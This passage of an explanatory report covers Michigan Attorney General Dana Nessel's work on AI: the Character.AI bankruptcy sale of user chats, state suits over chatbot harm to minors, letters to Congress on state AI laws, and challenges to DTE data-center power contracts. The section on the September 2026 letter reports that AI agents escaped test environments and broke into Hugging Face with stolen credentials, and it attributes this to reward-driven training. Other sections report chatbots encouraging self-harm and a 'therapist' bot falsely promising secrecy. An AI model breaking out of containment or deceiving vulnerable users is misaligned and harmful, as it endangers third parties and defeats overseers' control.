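There were two sales. In one, Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology, without the app or the users' chats. The states raised a privacy objection to that license on November 11, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the technology was a concern too, because if Character.AI built its models from data it had no right to collect,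 selling the models passes on the benefit of that data. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had made them.

#### Who protects the chats

The other sale covered the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts and chats. On October 27 the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court on the data. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

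That argument mattered because bankruptcy law protects customers' data mainly when a company has promised not to transfer it. Bot Mutiny pointed out that Character.AI had made no such promise. The attorneys general relied on a different line in the policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A lawyer can reconcile that line with Bot Mutiny's point by reading it as a promise about everyday business, with an exception for selling the whole company. A teenager confiding in a chatbot is much less likely to have read it that way. In tests by two consumer groups, one "therapist" character promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me".

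The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. By November 18 the court had ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), written for the Oregon Department of Justice. Thompson advises the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy but cannot block one.

The company had meanwhile chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash. The bidder had been registered in Delaware only the day before. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The judge approved the bidder on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave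 Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to the bidder, but the states did not.

Nessel was one of 42 attorneys general who made the main objection, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) announced on November 24. The proposed sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some chats were sexually explicit, and others dealt with self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to a user's profile and internet address, and the files included risk scores for users the company had flagged.

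The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data at a user's request, and could sell the data again. They cited a federal law that requires a company to get a parent's verified consent before passing on the personal data of a child under 13. They asked the judge to reject the terms and the bidder, and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

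#### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won its license for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said the new owner would keep the service running and needed the data so people could still reach their accounts and old chats. It also said that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would transfer.

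As of December 5, 2026, the court had not approved either sale. It had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete both deals around December 31.

Leaving out minors' accounts would be a real gain for the states, and it evidently did not ruin the price, since the winning bid had more than twice the cash of the opening bid. But the company can leave out only the minors it knows about. The states had warned in October that Character.AI did not check ages adequately from 2022 through 2025, so it had probably recorded many children as adults. The company could still transfer the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19. The exclusion also does not protect adults who told a fake therapist about their suicidal thoughts. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but users would be safer if the judge wrote specific limits into the sale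 order.

### The states that sued

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, a Republican who had signed both 2025 letters, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on January 8, 2026, before the company's bankruptcy. The suit was the first by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

Coleman alleged that the company had told families its service was safe for minors while its chatbots drew them into sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm. In one case, a child expressed suicidal intent more than 50 times and nobody alerted the parents. Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by lawyers at O'Melveny, describes the complaint as a template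 that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection laws. Michigan's law would be an obvious candidate because its exemption for authorized conduct probably never covered unlicensed chatbot makers.

Pennsylvania's medical board brought a narrower action on May 1, 2026, over a Character.AI character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. The board's case is easier to prove than Kentucky's because it does not have to show that a chatbot drove anyone to self-harm, but it does not address most of the problem. Florida also sued a chatbot company in 2026, but as of mid-October, Coleman was the only attorney general who had sued Character.AI.

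Nessel therefore had not sued Character.AI by then, although she had joined the notice in its bankruptcy. Her announcement about xAI mentions neither a lawsuit nor a subpoena. It is less clear whether she has used subpoenas against other AI companies or took part in the states' investigation of Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says "several states" investigated but names only Illinois.

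Joining a coalition costs a state far less than filing its own lawsuit, for which Kentucky hired a private firm with experience in the national opioid and social media cases. The coalition also benefited from Kentucky's suit, because the account figures in the October notice came from Kentucky's complaint, which drew on the company's own records up to March 2025. Without that suit, the other states might have had a much vaguer idea of how many children's chats were for sale.

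### What changed after the letters

The timing mostly suggests that the letters changed little. Meta told Reuters it had removed the passage about flirting with children before the August letter went out. xAI had restricted Grok before the January letter. In December 2025, the same month as the letter on sycophancy, OpenAI announced new rules for how its models should treat teenagers, but it had consulted outside organizations first, so the work had probably begun earlier.

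Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors in October 2025, two months after the August letter. This is the best evidence that the letters had an effect, but by then the company also faced lawsuits from families, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children, and a new California law on companion chatbots. Any of these could have mattered more than the letter, which set no deadline and which Nessel had not signed. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) notes that the company settled several of the families' lawsuits in 2026.

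Letters can still help prepare for a lawsuit because, like a notice of intended action, they make it harder for a company to claim ignorance later. The O'Melveny lawyers wrote that some companies were already changing their practices to prepare for possible investigations. If so, the threat of legal action may have influenced companies more than the requests in the letters, and Kentucky made that threat more believable by suing a month after the December letter.

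There is better evidence that the bankruptcy filings had an effect. The court appointed an ombudsman after the states and the US Trustee asked for one, and the company removed minors' accounts from the deal about a week after 42 attorneys general demanded it. The company did not say why, and a buyer might have refused the accounts anyway because holding young children's data without their parents' permission is legally risky.

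## Letters to Congress on AI regulation, and challenges to data center power contracts

Nessel's letters to chatbot companies mattered mainly because states can pass and enforce their own laws. In 2025 Congress twice considered taking away much of that power over AI, and Nessel joined other attorneys general in opposing both attempts. In September 2026 she signed another letter, asking Congress itself to regulate AI. She has stronger tools than letters in disputes over electricity for AI data centers, where she can demand evidence and take the state's utility regulator to court.

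### Two attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added an amendment to the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing any law on AI or automated decision-making for ten years. This was an unusual kind of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because it included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

Nessel and 38 other attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a proposed ban on state AI regulations, according to the list of signers in the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025). They argued that the ban was far too broad and would leave Americans without protection because Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Nessel called the ban "irresponsible and dangerous". Her office cited Michigan's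 law on AI in political campaigns as an example of state action.

The House passed the budget bill with the ban in it, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Nessel's office later said the attorneys general had "successfully opposed" the ban. They can claim some credit, because the signers included Republicans from Arkansas, Tennessee and Utah, which made the letter hard to dismiss as Democratic opposition to President Trump. But Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* noted that state lawmakers from both parties had also lobbied against the ban, and such a lopsided vote makes it hard to single out anyone's influence.

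The idea of blocking state AI laws came back within months, when Trump asked Congress in November 2025 to do so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on military policy. Thirty-six attorneys general, representing 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, objected on November 25. Nessel signed their letter, but New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the effort, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2025).

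The letter acknowledged that AI could bring benefits in areas such as health care. It also listed harms that state laws already addressed, including deepfakes, spam calls and the use of algorithms to set rents. The Alpena News' *Nessel pushes back on potential state AI law ban* quoted Nessel saying "every possible avenue should remain open to shield people from its harms".

Congress passed the defense bill in December without the ban. Trump had also considered suing states and withholding federal money from them. Reuters' sources said in November that this plan was on hold, but on December 11 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. Congress can override state laws, but an executive order alone cannot. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate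 AI* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the state and federal governments were still debating who should regulate AI.

### The case for a single national standard

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards instead of separate state rules. Trump has also argued that 50 sets of rules slow American companies down. A company usually sells the same AI model across the country, so it must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or maintain different versions. Both options cost money, and start-ups are less able than Google to afford the lawyers.

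Michigan News Source used a version of this argument against Nessel. It quoted Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, who compared AI to an airplane that no one wants regulated differently by each state it flies over. Castro also argued that discrimination, consumer protection and employment laws already cover much of the harm attributed to AI. The outlet presented this as a response to Nessel, although Castro's comments date from November 24, the day before the letter.

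The same article incorrectly reported that Nessel wants states to regulate AI instead of the federal government. In May 2025 she said Congress should work with the states, and the November letter asked for federal protections. She objected to removing the state laws when no federal ones existed. The attorneys general wrote that doing so "risks disastrous consequences for our communities".

That answers the airplane comparison well. States can leave aircraft safety to the federal government because a federal agency certifies and inspects aircraft, but neither attempt in 2025 would have created an equivalent for AI.

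Castro's point about existing law was weaker in Michigan in November 2025 than it is in general, because most licensed businesses were still exempt from the Michigan Consumer Protection Act. Since the Eli Lilly ruling, the act covers much more of what Castro had in mind.

The complaint about 50 rulebooks also applies more to some states than others. California requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data and requires the largest developers to explain how they would limit catastrophic risks. Rules like these affect how a company builds and releases a model. Michigan's deepfake laws mostly punish people who make or spread particular fakes, so OpenAI would not have to redesign anything to comply. A national standard for developers could leave laws like Michigan's in place, and Nessel would find it harder to oppose a narrower bill of that kind than either of the 2025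 proposals.

### The September 2026 letter

In a letter to Congress dated September 23, 2026, Nessel and 25 other attorneys general, led by New York's Letitia James, called for immediate regulation of the AI industry. This went much further than asking Congress to leave the states alone.

They were reacting to incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, reported that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own agents, which had left a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open internet and acted dangerously there, according to The Alpena News' *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), a reprint of her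 office's announcement.

The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving its goal. If the reward doesn't depend on how the model achieves the goal, the model can learn to break through a barrier when it should stop. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reported that they also accused OpenAI of playing down the Hugging Face attack at first. Nessel said the country should not be "allowing big tech to regulate itself".

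The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what the coalition wanted in any federal law:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts;
- government investigations of AI incidents, with public findings;
- experienced people making safety decisions without pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people;
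- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

Nessel's defense of state laws in 2025 is consistent with asking for federal ones, provided the federal rules are a minimum. Congress took this approach in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the federal robocall law, which lets state attorneys general sue under it and allows stricter state rules on calls within a state. A similar AI law could require developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency while still letting New York require its own report within 72 hours, as its law will from January 1, 2027.

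The attorneys general probably made a federal law harder to pass by insisting that state laws also remain in place. Nessel's announcement cited OpenAI's call for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" as a sign that even the industry wants rules, but OpenAI had asked for national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. A company might accept a strict federal law in return for relief from state laws, but has much less reason to accept one that leaves them all in place.

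The incidents are also a better argument for national rules than deepfakes are. An agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a computer anywhere, and Michigan cannot negotiate an international agreement on the pace of AI development. State laws could still be useful if Congress does nothing or passes a weak law.

The coalition was far less bipartisan than in 2025. Connecticut Daily Intel identified only one Republican among the signers, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. Ohio, Tennessee and Utah had signed both 2025 letters but not this one. Republicans were also worried about the Hugging Face attack, and 15 of them had written to OpenAI in August to demand that it preserve records and halt some tests. But they were evidently more willing to defend their own states' power than to ask for new federal regulation. The Trump administration was rejecting such regulation at the time, so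 the letter had little chance of quick success.

### How Michigan approves a data center's power

DTE Electric, a Michigan utility with more than two million customers, charges most of them standard rates that the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC) has approved. DTE can instead negotiate a special contract with a very large customer and ask the MPSC to approve it. The governor appoints the MPSC's three members, and the attorney general represents utility customers in cases before them.

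The MPSC can review a special contract in two ways. In a contested case, Nessel and other parties can demand documents, file testimony and challenge the utility's evidence before the MPSC decides. In an *ex parte* review, the MPSC decides without a hearing, which state law allows for a rate change that will not cause "an increase in the cost of service" to customers. Nessel can ask the MPSC to rehear a case, and she can appeal to the Michigan Court of Appeals.

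Nessel's main worry is that demand for AI computing will fall short. DTE has to invest in power supplies and equipment for a data center and recover the money over many years. If the data center closes early or uses less electricity than planned, DTE's other customers will have to pay for what it built, unless the contract prevents this. Nessel told Michigan Public in February 2026 that she feared those customers would face near-term costs even if everything went to plan.

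Nessel has challenged DTE's contracts for two data centers. The main terms below are from *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2025) and *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (Allnutt, 2026).

| | Saline Township | Van Buren Township |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary | Google |
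| Contracted power | 1,383 megawatts | About 1,000 megawatts |
| Length | At least 19 years | 20 years |
| Minimum bill | 80% of contracted use | 80% of contracted use |
| Further protection | Up to 10 years of minimum bills if the site closes early | 15-year payment guarantee |
| Type of review | *Ex parte* | Contested case |

### The Saline Township contracts

Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital announced the $7 billion Saline Township data center in October 2025. It would stand on farmland south of Ann Arbor, and its contracted demand exceeds the 1,150-megawatt capacity of the last gas-fired power plant built in Michigan. Nessel asked for a contested case because DTE had heavily redacted the public copies of its two contracts. The MPSC refused and approved them *ex parte* on December 18, 2025, reasoning that they would not raise other customers' costs. It noted that it had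 often approved special contracts this way, including ones for Ford and the University of Michigan.

The MPSC also made it a condition that DTE absorb any cost of serving the data center that it cannot recover from Green Chile, and that it cut the data center's supply before anyone else's in a power emergency. MPSC chair Dan Scripps told WXYZ, a Detroit television station, that "customers are still protected" even if AI turns out to be a bubble. DTE has maintained that it will not pass the costs on to other customers. It estimated that they would gain about $300 million because the data center would help pay the electricity system's fixed costs.

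These protections are much stronger than DTE's standard terms for large users, which require a five-year contract and a minimum bill of 50 to 60 percent. If the data center used only half of its contracted power, Green Chile would still have to pay for 80 percent of the contracted amount, or about 1,106 megawatts.

Nessel objects that she cannot check whether the protections are enough. For example, she wanted to see what collateral Green Chile must provide, which would be very important if Green Chile went bankrupt. She also doubted that DTE could act as the financial backstop. Scripps said the MPSC had reviewed all the redacted material, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Environmental groups that also appealed say the approval exposed customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs, Davidson (2026) reported. In a contested case, the parties could have tested that figure and DTE's $300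 million figure.

#### The dispute over "aggregate" revenues

More specifically, Nessel objected to how DTE accepted the conditions. The MPSC had told DTE to state that Green Chile's payments would cover the costs of serving it, so that other customers would not have to. On January 15, 2026, DTE wrote that Green Chile's "aggregate revenues" would cover those costs. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026), she argued that DTE had promised only that the payments would exceed the costs by the end of the contract.

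Suppose, with invented figures, that a data center pays $100 million a year for 20 years. Serving it costs $130 million a year for four years and $80 million a year for the other sixteen. In total, it pays $2 billion and costs $1.8 billion to serve, so it passes the test in aggregate. But in each of the four expensive years, its payments fall $30 million short, and other customers may have to cover the difference.

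On March 27 the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC) refused to rehear or reopen the case. It found that Nessel lacked standing to ask for a rehearing and had identified no error that would justify one, according to its *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026). It also said the word "aggregate" did not change or endanger the protections. Nessel's office took this as a hint that the MPSC had intended to allow temporary subsidies all along. The statement could equally mean that the MPSC still holds DTE to the original promise, which would help customers in a later dispute.

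#### The appeal

Nessel went to the Court of Appeals in April. In the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE's Saline Data Center* (2026), her office argues that the law allows *ex parte* approval only for a change to "rates or rate schedules", and that DTE itself had said its application made no such change. Her brief, filed on August 6, adds that DTE's own filings projected a rate increase for at least one category of customer, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE's Saline Data Center* (2026).

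The MPSC says that it found no increase in costs and that decades of court decisions support its approach. Its long practice is a reasonable answer to Nessel's first argument but a weaker one to her second, because the exemption does not apply if costs will rise, however often the MPSC has used it. The court would have to decide what DTE's filings show.

If Nessel wins, the court could void the approval and send the contracts back for a contested case. That would not necessarily stop the data center. No ruling was known as of early December 2026.

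### The Google contracts

Nessel got a contested case over Google's planned data center in Van Buren Township. According to Planet Detroit, it was Michigan's first for a "hyperscale" data center, the industry's term for the largest kind. Her office could finally examine contracts with "real numbers and structures", as she put it in June 2026, and it filed testimony asking for stronger terms. She told Michigan Public that DTE might build the infrastructure and the companies might then lose interest in the site without having to pay for all of it (*Nessel doubles down on Google data center concerns*, 2026).

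The MPSC approved the contracts unanimously around October 1. Two weeks later the township's planning commission approved the site plan, the last major permit the project needed, according to House (2026) in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*. On October 30 Nessel asked the MPSC to impose stronger protections or reject the deal, Law360 reported in *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval*. No decision on her request had been publicly reported by early December.

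Nessel objects most strongly to the 20-year version of the aggregate test. Her office says in The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts* (2026) that the MPSC conceded that other customers will subsidize the data center from 2035 to 2038. If that account of the order is accurate, her suspicion of the word "aggregate" in the Saline case looks better founded than it did in March.

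Four years of subsidy could be a good deal for customers if they gain more in the other sixteen, but that depends on forecasts of a data center's costs and electricity use two decades ahead. Nobody can confirm the result until the contract is almost over, and some of the households that pay extra in 2036 will have moved away before any later benefit arrives. Nessel's petition asks for a system to track the costs and benefits, which seems worth having even if the MPSC keeps the 20-year test, because it would show early whether DTE's forecasts were going wrong.

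If Nessel wins the Saline appeal, a contested case would reveal more of the contracts and create a record of evidence for later challenges. But the MPSC would still make the decision, and it approved Google's contracts after a contested case. If the appeal is still pending when Nessel leaves office, Savit will have to decide whether to pursue it.
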